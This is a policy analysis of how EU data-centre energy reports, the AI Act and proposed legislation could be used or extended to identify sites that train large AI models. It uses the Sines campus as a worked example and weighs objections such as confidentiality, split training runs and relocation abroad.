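The traffic fields do not count the data that chips exchange during training, and the training data is small. Fifteen trillion tokens (word fragments) take up about 60 terabytes, or 0.00006 exabytes. Text-based inference also needs little external traffic. The simulated 1 MW inference site handled about 1.2 billion prompts a day at its busiest setting. Assuming 10 kilobytes for each prompt and its answer, that is 0.0044 exabytes a year.

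Low traffic at a large site could therefore help to rule out video streaming or file storage, but it would not distinguish training from inference. The exception is a training run divided between distant sites. If two sites exchanged 2 terabytes of updates every 30 seconds for 90 days, each would send about 0.5 exabytes, which is a lot for a site with few customers. However, developers can use methods that exchange much less data.

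#### Using the signs together

A site with high density, high load, warm coolant and little traffic very probably runs AI or scientific computing. An official could then remove most of the supercomputers by name, since public institutions run nearly all of them and publish what they are for. This would also exclude some AI training, because researchers train models on public supercomputers too. Cryptocurrency mining companies should also be fairly easy to recognise from the operator's name.

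Inference sites would remain on the list because no combination of annual figures reliably separates them from training sites. Both use the same chips, racks and cooling, and they often have the same operator.

### What more frequent power readings would show

A large training run makes a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, because in each step the accelerators calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on a whole facility could detect this pattern.

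Their program divides the power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and searches each one for a frequency that stands out. It then looks for a sequence of these frequencies that changes only slowly from piece to piece. It allows some change because real training runs speed up and slow down. Inference produces no such sequence because the mix of requests constantly changes. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

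Detection required at least two meter readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Two readings a second add up to 63 million a year, while the European database has one annual total.

These results come from a model of data-centre power, not from measurements at a real site. Kimpson and colleagues list several things that could set off the detector when no training is taking place. Inference can have a regular rhythm when an operator processes a large batch of requests offline or devotes a group of servers to reading prompts. Scientific programs that repeat the same calculation can also have one. The power-management circuit of a single Nvidia A100 produced a slow oscillation near the frequencies they were searching.

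Grid operators already meter large customers in the EU, typically every 15 minutes. These readings are far too infrequent to show individual training steps, but they could show a site going from 10 MW to 90 MW one afternoon and staying there for two months. The daily pattern of power use is a less dependable way to tell training from inference. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the inference site's daily rise and fall faded as the site filled up, while the training site also had a daily pattern because its users submitted more jobs during the day.

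### Short, rented and divided training runs

Annual totals are poorly suited to finding training runs because the runs can be short. On the B300 figures, a 100 MW site could pass the AI Act's threshold in a day and a half, or 0.4% of the year, and then go back to serving customers. The run would make no visible difference to the site's annual energy use. Even a three-month run would be hard to see, because the equipment would probably have been busy with other work otherwise. Most runs would also be over before the report arrived.

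A larger gap is that the reports would rarely name OpenAI or Anthropic, because cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity the two companies use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. This matters for the AI Act, because its duties fall on the company that provides the model, not the owner of the building.

Dividing a training run between sites makes each site look less important. Five sites with 2 MW of B300s each could together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 15 days, if the connections between them were fast enough. Under the law, the compute of the whole run counts, but the database would only show five unremarkable entries. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training over more clusters once they can no longer gain by making runs longer. Some of those clusters could be outside the EU, where nobody has to report to the Commission.

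### How outsiders find AI data centres

An official looking for AI sites would probably get further, at least at first, with public data collected by researchers than with the European reports. As of December 2026, Epoch AI's data covers 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and identifies many of their owners, users and chips. Of these details, the European form would directly reveal only some of the owners.

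Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then look for the cooling equipment, back-up generators and substation that distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse. They estimate the heat that the cooling units can remove from the number and size of the fans, and work back to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

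The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each. From these, its cooling was estimated at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 GW because researchers had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. It now expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method doesn't work on some Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside. An operator's report would settle such cases if the operator used the right units.

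Satellite images are most useful where other records are missing or out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on permits and company statements, and as one possible tool for verifying international agreements on AI. The images can show land clearing and new roofs years before an operator has to report the site to the European database.

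Permits can reveal a site's planned size just as early. Under EU rules on industrial emissions, a site generally needs a permit if its generators can burn fuel at a rate of 50 MW or more, which corresponds to about 20 MW of electricity from diesel engines. Grid-connection agreements state the maximum power the operator has reserved. Public access to these records varies by country, and so do permit rules. *Power and Place* (2026), Slaughter and May's legal guide for data-centre developers, has separate chapters for France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands. Both permits and grid agreements can also cover far more capacity than developers eventually build.

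Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on the United States and on large sites, and Epoch AI says many sites below 100 MW could be missing. A complete European database would help most with these smaller sites.

### Four named sites in the EU

Euronews (2026) describes four large projects for AI and other computing: in Sines, Portugal; in Lappeenranta, Finland; near Lille, France; and in Strängnäs, Sweden. Only the Sines project was operating by mid-2026.

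| Site | Public information | Compulsory entry in the European database by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sines | 33 MW of IT power in use; a further 200 MW planned; permits for 1.2 GW | At most a report for 2025, before the main AI equipment was due to start |
| Lappeenranta | Completion due in 2027, with capacity for outside customers | None |
| Near Lille | 240 MW planned | None |
| Strängnäs | 350–750 MW possible | None |

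If the Lappeenranta site opens on time, its first report will be due in May 2028. The database might include the three unfinished sites earlier if their developers volunteered design figures under the new rating rules. Newspapers have already reported roughly where all three will be and how much power two of them might have.

Sines is a good test of the form because outsiders know so much about the site. Start Campus built and runs the data centre, Nscale supplies the AI equipment, and Microsoft is the customer, according to Peck's *Start Campus, Nscale to deploy NVIDIA Blackwell in the EU*. Start Campus would most likely report the building as a colocation data centre, and the report would not have to name Nscale or Microsoft.

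The power figure for 2026 could also be misleading. Nscale's servers were due to start running early in the year. If all 33 MW had been installed at the beginning of April, and the building had held nothing else, Start Campus would report an average of about 25 MW for the year. That figure would reach the Commission by May 2027, more than a year after the April 2026 satellite image on Epoch AI's page for the site.

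An official who had the correct 33 MW but assumed H100s would calculate about 23,600 accelerators. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 32,000 H100s, so the official's estimate would be about a quarter too low, which is quite good for a first look at an unknown site.

The official would probably also guess correctly that the building contained AI equipment. Technology Magazine's *Nscale* reports racks of more than 130 kW there. If each rack took up 2.5 m², that would be over 50 kW per square metre, and the building would look unusually dense even if ordinary servers filled half of it.

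Based on the B300 figures, a training run on the existing equipment could pass the AI Act's threshold in under five days, but a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 20 months. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Expands Microsoft AI Deal With 66,000 Rubin GPUs in Portugal* (2026) describes a second, 200 MW building for a newer generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects the site's peak computing capacity to rise almost fifteenfold as its IT power rises sevenfold, which would cut the larger run to about 40 days.

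Satellite images of Sines already show the outlines of further buildings and cleared land to the east. The database would show the second building only after its first calendar year of operation. If Start Campus reports the campus as a single data centre, the building might then appear only as part of a larger total.

An official could not tell from the public sources or the form whether anyone trains large models at Sines. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user, but Microsoft both trains models and runs them for customers, and it could rent the capacity to another developer. Start Campus might not know either, since it supplies the building but not the servers. The official would have to ask Nscale or Microsoft.

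## What an extension to AI facilities would require

Six additions to the form would give officials most of the information they would otherwise have to request about a site such as Sines: how many accelerators it has, who uses them and when they arrive. The reports would still not show whether the equipment is used to train models or to answer users' requests. The legal power used to make the sustainability rules probably covers only some of the six additions, so the others would need a different legal basis.

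### Six additions to the form

The additions need their own minimum size, because the existing 500 kW threshold would make hundreds of operators with little AI equipment report on it. A reasonable minimum would be a peak of 10¹⁹ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which is about 5,000 H100s, or 5.3 MW of the B300s at Sines. At 40% utilisation, that much equipment would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days.

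| Addition | Gap it closes | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of accelerators | The same power can supply chips of very different speeds | Small for a company that owns the servers; a landlord has to ask its tenants |
| Peak compute | Sites with different chips are hard to compare | Almost none if the database calculates it |
| Largest connected cluster | One cluster of 16,000 GPUs looks like 2,000 separate servers | Little work, but it reveals the network design |
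| Name of any customer above the size limit | The form doesn't name the AI developer | Little work, but very sensitive commercially |
| Notice six months before opening | A site can run for over sixteen months before its first report | One extra form, with corrections if plans change |
| Update within 30 days of a large expansion | Yearly averages understate growing sites | A few short reports a year |

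Operators should report the chips and leave the peak compute to the database. Nvidia's specifications give several peak speeds for the H100, depending on the number format and on whether the chip skips zeros in a fixed pattern, a feature called sparsity. For a hall with 16,000 H100s, the total could be any of these:

- 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second with 16-bit numbers
- 3.2 × 10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers
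- 6.3 × 10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers and sparsity

Two operators with identical halls could therefore report figures four times apart. If the database held one agreed speed for each type of chip, it could apply the same formula everywhere:

peak compute = sum of (number of chips of each type × agreed speed of that type)

The cluster field needs a rule for when machines count as connected. Under a US executive order of October 2023, they had to be in a single data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. An EU rule should also cover neighbouring buildings on one network. Otherwise, a campus with one cluster spread across four buildings could report it as four.

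Naming customers is harder because the European Commission's 2024 Regulation requires only operators to report, even when customers own the servers. At Sines, Start Campus could name Nscale but might not know whom Nscale serves. The company that owns the servers would therefore have to report as well as the one that runs the building. Companies would probably resist this addition most, since their contracts often promise secrecy. Without it, the records would omit the AI developer at almost every rented site.

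Giving advance notice would be less work than it sounds, because a developer has already stated the planned power in its application for a grid connection. Six months' notice of a site that opened on 1 January 2026 would have reached the Commission more than 22 months before the site's first compulsory report.

Updates within the year need a trigger, such as a 25% rise in peak compute since the last report. The operator of a site that grew tenfold would then send ten updates if it grew in small steps, or two if it grew in two large steps.

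### Proposals for registers of chips and clusters

Several researchers and governments have proposed registers of computing power, mostly by following the chips or the customers instead of the buildings.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. Authorities would also monitor the supply chain to stop anyone from gathering a large stock of untracked chips. The inspections depend on knowing where the chips are, because a developer could otherwise train on unrecorded chips that inspectors would not sample.

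Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues discussed an international chip registry as part of their general case for governing AI through computing power. Makers and sellers would report each transfer of an advanced chip, so governments would know who had enough to train large models. Sastry and colleagues also warned of risks to privacy and commercial secrets, and recommended excluding small-scale and non-AI computing.

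A record of chip sales would reach officials before a data centre opened, and it wouldn't depend on the operator's cooperation. It would miss chips sold before the record began, and resales could make it unreliable. The EU would also depend on foreign companies for most entries, since Nvidia and its largest competitors are American.

Cloud companies could supply the missing information about customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies keep records of who uses large amounts of computing and help governments verify what developers report. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, because it bills for them, and it can report this without looking at the customer's data.

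The US government came closest to requiring a register of clusters. Under the 2023 executive order, any company that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second was to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, partly to judge whether American AI companies could meet the needs of national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

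That limit was high enough that it would have excluded the equipment at Sines (6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second), although a cluster at the limit can pass the AI Act's threshold in about three days. The American design was also better than the European form because it placed the duty to report on whoever possessed the cluster, so a landlord that owned none of the chips would not have been the only company reporting.

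California's legislature used the same cluster size in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required cluster operators to identify customers that bought enough computing to train one of the largest models. Operators would have kept these records themselves, so the state would have had to ask for them.

All these proposals date from before the first European reports were due, so none could build on those reports. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) deals directly with reporting under the Directive, but for environmental reasons. Onitiu and colleagues argue that an operator can achieve good PUE and WUE scores by building ever larger AI facilities, even as local electricity and water use rises. Their remedies include individual reporting, a baseline that accounts for water stress, and monitoring of efficiency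 gains over time against growing demand for AI. Following a site in this way could help officials notice a new AI hall, although Onitiu and colleagues don't propose it for that purpose.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues for standardised disclosure about AI so that insurers, auditors, buyers and investors can judge its risks, and it lists "compute allocation" among the things to standardise. An insurer would probably care more about a company's total compute than about where each cluster is. Published plans for using the European database itself to identify AI training sites are hard to find.

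### Sharing existing reports with the AI Office

The quickest legal route is to use the reports as they are. The Commission's energy department runs the database, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is in the Commission's digital department. The 2024 Regulation gives the whole Commission access, so an energy official could probably send the AI Office a list of all sites above 50 MW without breaching the confidentiality clause, as long as the list stayed inside the Commission.

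It is less clear whether the AI Office may use the list for its own work. The phrase "planning and decision making" in recital 11 would support such use, but the European Commission also included a specific rule on reuse in Article 5(6), which allows it for European statistics and only in aggregated form. An operator could argue that the Commission would not have needed that rule if officials were free to reuse individual reports for any purpose.

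Competition law offers a comparison. In Case 85/87, *Dow Benelux*, the Court of Justice held in 1989 that the Commission could not use information from an inspection for a purpose it had not stated, but could open a new inquiry to check something it had learned by chance. In Case C-67/91, on Spanish banks, the Court held in 1992 that national authorities could not use information they had received as evidence, but could use it to justify starting their own case.

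The rules in those cases expressly limited how officials could use the information. The 2024 Regulation has no such provision, so the AI Office's position should be at least as strong as those officials' was. The safest course would still be to treat a database entry as a lead and collect any evidence separately.

Collecting that evidence could be difficult. Under the AI Act's 2024 text, the AI Office can demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models, but not from a company that only runs a data centre. It could ask Start Campus, for example, but the company would not have to answer. National AI authorities would get even less information, because each Member State may see only the reports from its own territory.

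Sharing the reports would still give the AI Office a list of large sites and a contact at each, with no new work for operators. The list would have the same blanks, errors and missing sites as the database.

### Amending the 2024 Regulation

The six additions differ widely in how well they fit Article 33(3), which covers only sustainability rating.

| Addition | Possible sustainability reason | Likely to fit Article 33(3)? |
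|---|---|---|
| Number and type of accelerators | Measuring how efficiently the equipment computes | Probably |
| Peak compute | The same | Probably |
| Largest connected cluster | Large training runs can cause rapid swings in power use | Doubtful |
| Customer's name | None that is obvious | No |
| Notice before opening | Planning for electricity, water and waste heat | Arguable |
| Updates within the year | Keeping labels accurate | Arguable |

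The Commission has interpreted its power fairly broadly before. The current form includes redundancy and data traffic, which are only loosely related to sustainability. But the Commission has since become stricter. In the memorandum to its March 2026 draft of the rating rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (European Commission, 2026), it explains that it removed the traffic fields because the label wouldn't use them and parts of the industry found them difficult to report. By that standard, a customer field would be rejected, and even an accelerator count would need a role in the rating.

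The Commission's first review of the rating scheme could create that role. The March draft set a deadline of 31 March 2029 for the review, but The Brussels Times reported in September that it would come by the end of 2028. The March draft lists eight possible changes for the review to consider, including indicators for how efficiently computing equipment uses energy, and full or partial auditing of the reports.

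An efficiency indicator could be used to calculate a site's peak compute. If operators had to report peak operations per second for each kilowatt of equipment, including accelerators, an official could multiply that figure by the installed power, without knowing the type or number of the site's chips. This works only if the benchmark covers accelerators. If the Commission chose one that mainly tests CPUs, the calculation would produce another misleading figure. Uptime Institute wanted the rating scheme to address the efficiency of IT infrastructure for its own sake, so such a proposal could have support from outside AI policy.

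Auditing would also help with the existing fields. An auditor could spot a power figure with three extra zeros and compare an accelerator count with invoices or a sample of racks. Requiring audits only above 10 MW would have covered 55 entries in the first round.

These changes would take time. The review must end in a report to Parliament and the Council, but the Commission has to propose a revision only "where appropriate". It adopted the current rating rules about twenty months after starting the technical study behind them. If it adopted a revision during 2029, the new fields could appear in the reports due in May 2030 at the earliest, and more likely a year later.

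### New legislation

Parliament and the Council can go beyond Article 33(3) by passing a new law. Two proposals, one on energy standards and one on computing capacity, could include an AI reporting duty.

#### Minimum performance standards

The preparatory work for the minimum standards suggests that they will focus on buildings more than chips. The European Commission's *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres* describes a study that builds on the first two rounds of reporting, when the reporting form had no fields for accelerators. The study also aims to avoid duplicating existing measures. It began in late January 2026 and should take about 24 months, but the Commission plans to propose the standards in the second quarter of 2027, more than six months before the study is due to end. Consultants are unlikely to design a whole new inventory of AI equipment in that time.

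A standard for computing efficiency would give officials a reason to collect data on a site's equipment, because they couldn't enforce the standard without it. A field that served only AI oversight, such as customer names, would probably need a second legal basis, because the Energy Efficiency Directive rests on the EU's treaty power over energy.

#### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a closer fit because it already concerns computing capacity. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Under Article 15, it would monitor the supply of computing capacity, customer demand, and the gap between them.

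The data the Commission would need depends on the unit of capacity. It can add up megawatts without knowing anything about chips, but to measure AI computing it would need the number and type of accelerators. Calculating an EU-wide total would give the Commission the beginnings of a facility register only if it used reports on individual sites rather than national estimates or market research. According to the memorandum, the proposal would use the yearly monitoring under the EU's existing digital targets, so a quarterly or monthly register is unlikely without an amendment.

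The proposal's treaty basis would leave room for a compulsory report on AI facilities. The proposal relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market, and Article 173(3), which covers industrial competitiveness. Article 173(3) excludes harmonising national laws, so a compulsory report would have to rest on Article 114. That article is also the main basis of the AI Act, which is a good precedent for a common EU duty replacing differing national ones.

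The proposal also offers a practical way to learn about a data centre before it opens. Member States would designate acceleration zones for data centres, and each country would have a single information point for developers. By 2030, a developer should be able to get all its permits within 18 months, or 12 months inside a zone, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The information point would need to know a project's location and likely size long before its servers arrived. Lawmakers could require it to send those details to the Commission, at almost no cost to the developer.

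The EU could also ask for disclosure in exchange for "strategic project" status, which the Commission would grant to some data centres. The Commission could require applicants to report their accelerator counts and customer names. This would be easier to pass than a duty on all data centres, but a developer that wanted to stay out of the register could choose not to apply.

The timing is politically awkward for a compulsory register of AI chips. The proposal is meant to attract data centres, and European Commission officials describe its measures as the least intrusive that would work. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported in November on a leaked draft of a voluntary agreement to speed up expansion. If the Commission prefers voluntary promises on energy, it probably won't propose a compulsory register. Members of Parliament and national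 governments could add one, but they already have to settle a dispute over access to the cloud market. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a research briefing from November, reports that some companies and groups, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory.

Staffing could also be a constraint. The Commission expects to need 25 full-time staff for the whole act, ten of them additional. Most of the act concerns cloud services and public procurement, so few of these staff would be available to check reports from data centres.

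### Starting from the model

The AI Act instead collects information from the company that provides a model. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computing used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. A provider whose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP must also notify the Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it knows that the model will reach that level. A data-centre report covering the same training run could arrive more than a year later.

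Annex XI doesn't require the provider to say where it trained the model. An official could try to work this out by comparing the documentation with the database. Suppose that a provider reports a 60-day run that used 100 GWh. Its average power was:

100,000 MWh ÷ (60 × 24 hours) = 69 MW

Few sites in the European database could supply that much power. A site would be a good candidate if it were the only one with enough installed power and high enough energy use that year. But the provider might have included cooling in its figure. In that case, with a PUE of 1.2, the computers would have drawn only 58 MW, and more sites might qualify. If no site matched, the official couldn't tell whether the provider had trained the model abroad, divided the run between sites, or used a data centre that hadn't reported.

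One extra line in the documentation would resolve most of this. Providers could give the ReferenceID of each European site they used, and the address of each site elsewhere. Because the ReferenceID is permanent, it would link the model to the right database entry even years later. A provider that rents its computing might have to ask its cloud company for the number.

The Commission might be able to add that line to Annex XI without a new law, because Article 53(6) of the AI Act allows it to amend the annex by delegated act in light of "evolving technological developments". A provider could object that a building's location is not a technological development. The Commission could answer that developers now split training runs between distant sites, which makes a total compute figure harder to check unless officials know where each part took place.

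In individual cases, the AI Office may be able to identify facilities without waiting for an extension. Providers of models with systemic risk must protect the "physical infrastructure" of those models, and the AI Office can request additional information that is necessary to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. Compliance with this duty is hard to assess without knowing which facilities the provider uses.

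This is the best route for identifying training sites, because the provider knows what it trained and where. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer that trained a model in Europe purely for its own research might not have to document it. A new cluster would also be missing from the records until someone used it to train a model that the Act covers. The accelerator and expansion fields would fill this second gap.

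### Objections to an extension

Operators could fairly complain of mission creep if AI officials planned inspections using figures supplied for a sustainability rating. The Commission is already widening the use of the data, though so far within energy and industrial policy. A reporting duty that serves AI oversight should have its own legal text, with a stated purpose and a list of who may see the reported data. That is a good reason to base the duty on new legislation or the AI Act rather than on a broad reading of Article 33(3).

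More sensitive questions might also lead fewer operators to report, when participation is already low. But the extension would cover only a few dozen sites, so officials could check each form by hand and call any operator that hadn't sent one, which they can't do for every 500 kW server room. If the AI questions were on a separate form, a company that refused to answer them could still file its energy report. Fines larger than Germany's maximum of €100,000 would also help. The AI Act allows fines on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

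The security objection is stronger here than for energy data. Outsiders can already find large data centres, but a list of which developer uses which cluster would show a thief where to look for valuable model weights. The Commission could reduce this risk, though not remove it, by keeping the customer and cluster fields in a separate system, open only to a few named officials, and by leaving them off the public label. If it can't protect such a system, it would do better to leave the customer names with the cloud companies and ask for them when it needs them, as in the Californian bill.

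A developer might split its equipment between sites to stay below the limit. Five sites with 2 MW of B300s each would have a peak of about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second per site, well under the limit of 10¹⁹, but a combined peak of 1.9 × 10¹⁹. The limit would therefore need to apply to the customer's total across all sites as well as to each building. No single landlord could calculate that total, so the customer would have to report it. A developer could still divide its contracts between subsidiaries, so the law would also need to count companies under common control as one.

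Moving abroad is a more serious concern for training than for most computing. Users don't notice where a model was trained, so the work can go wherever power is cheap and permits are quick. Still, a 33 MW AI site costs roughly a billion euros with its chips, and a few extra forms a year would hardly affect that investment. Some developers might care more about keeping their customers secret than about avoiding the paperwork. The AI Act would still apply to developers who moved if they sold the model in the EU, and a location field in the model's documentation would cover foreign sites too.

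The hardest objection to answer is that the EU has little frontier training to register. A 90-day run for a leading 2026 model would need more than six times the power now installed at Sines. For now, a European register would mostly list sites that run models or train smaller ones. Epoch AI's public data would remain the better guide to the largest runs, which take place in the United States.

That could change while the rules are in force. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* puts the EU's data-centre capacity at 12 GW in 2025 and 28 GW by 2030. The Commission also plans AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if those chips were H100s, one gigafactory would have a peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, twice the old American limit. A reporting duty is easier to write into the permits for such sites than to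 impose after they open. European sites that only run models also need protection, because a company that trained its model in Texas must copy the weights to Frankfurt to run it there.
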